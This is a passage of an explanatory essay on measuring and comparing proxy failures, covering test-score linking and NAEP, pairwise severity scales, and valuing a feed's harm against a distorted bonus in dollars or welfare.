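Another method compares two tests using extra questions that both groups answer. Suppose one group of students takes test X and averages 60 points, another takes test Y and averages 75, and both answer the same 20 extra questions. The first group gets 12 of these right on average and the second gets 14. Among students who took Y, each extra correct answer goes with 5 more points on Y. The first group got 2 fewer right, so it would have averaged about 75 − 2 × 5 = 65 on Y, and 60 on X corresponds to about 65 on Y. The calculation assumes that the extra questions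 relate to test Y in the same way in both groups.

In the late 1990s, the US Congress asked whether this kind of linking could put existing state and commercial tests on one scale, which might have made a new national test unnecessary. *Uncommon Measures* (1999), a report by a National Research Council committee, concluded that it was not feasible to put all the tests on a single scale or to report individual students' scores from all of them on the NAEP scale. The committee thought a link between two particular tests could work under limited conditions. The validity of the results would depend on how similar the tests were in content, format, measurement error, use and consequences.

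Changes in stakes are a particular problem for measuring proxy failure, because raising the stakes puts a proxy under pressure. A link made before optimisation becomes inaccurate as the proxy fails. If researchers had linked the Texas state test to NAEP in 1994 by matching standard deviations, then by 1998 the link would have implied a NAEP reading gain for white fourth graders more than twice the real one.

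The committee's answer leaves some comparisons open. Averages over many students are easier to link than individual scores, and Reardon and colleagues compared only state averages. But the tests the committee considered were at least meant to measure similar skills in similar children.

### An anchor between a feed and a bonus

No system is both a feed and a bonus scheme, so the two have no equivalent of common test-takers. A common question is easier to imagine, since researchers could ask a platform's users and a company's shareholders whether they would rather go back to the way things were before the change, and compare the percentages who say yes.

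However, the same question can measure different things in different groups. Higgins and colleagues discuss the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, a 36-item test of social ability. Researchers use it in many countries and clinical groups, and frequently compare total scores between populations. But studies have found that a single total often fits the answers poorly, and that the items can group together differently even between ethnic and linguistic groups in one country. If 36 identical items don't guarantee a common scale for one ability, a single question put to both users and shareholders is unlikely to guarantee one.

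Another possibility is to have one panel read descriptions of many failures, two at a time, and say which of each pair is worse. The formula that turns people's choices into reward-model scores could then turn the panel's choices into a severity scale. If 73% of the panel judged failure A worse than failure B, A would be one point higher on that scale.

Researchers can test such a scale. If 73% also judged B to be worse than C, the formula predicts that 88% should judge A to be worse than C. If the real figure were 60%, the panel's judgements would not fit on a single scale. Even a scale that passed this test would measure only how severe the failures seemed to this panel from these descriptions. Teachers might rank the failures differently from investors.

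### Money and welfare

Money is the most obvious anchor because firm value is already measured in dollars. To measure feed quality in dollars too, researchers could ask users how much they would need to be paid to accept the worse of two feeds.

Putting failures in dollars, though, measures the damage they caused, not how far the proxy diverged from its target. The 0.05 SD gap between state tests and NAEP isn't itself a loss of learning, so its cost depends on what officials did because they believed the higher figure, such as keeping a programme that didn't work. The legal language model had a far larger standardised gap, but it was an experiment, and if nobody relied on its answers, it did almost no damage. The ranking of the two failures could easily reverse in dollars. Many people who ask which failure was worse want to know about damage, which a proxy-divergence index doesn't measure.

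Valuing the damage again raises the question of whether people's behaviour shows what they value. Some economists hold that an addict's drug use reflects her preferences by definition. John and colleagues point out that this assumes away any failure in how her brain values the drug. Valuing a feed by how much time people choose to spend on it would likewise assume away any failure in how they value the feed. John and colleagues also note that prices can leave out costs to third parties, such as pollution. Similarly, the amount users would pay for a feed leaves out the harm to people attacked in hostile posts.

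Suppose researchers settle all this and find that a bad feed costs a million users \$2 each, or \$2 million in total, while a distorted bonus costs a company's shareholders \$3 million. In dollars, the bonus is the worse failure. But a dollar usually matters more to someone with less money. If the users have incomes of \$30,000 and the shareholders \$120,000, and well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a dollar is worth four times as much to a user. The feed's cost is then equivalent to \$8 million of shareholders' money, which makes the feed the worse failure.

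Using welfare as the anchor makes this adjustment explicit, but welfare is harder to measure than money. Researchers could ask users and shareholders to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, but they would have to assume that the steps are equal and mean the same to everyone. The effects may also be too small to detect, since changes in ranking had little effect on well-being in the experiments that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed.

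A common scale also requires deciding whose welfare counts and how to treat losses that come years later, such as those of a badly taught child. Better data won't settle these value judgements, but researchers can report how much the ranking depends on them. In the example, the feed is the worse failure for anyone who thinks a dollar lost by a user matters more than 1.5 times as much as a dollar lost by a shareholder.
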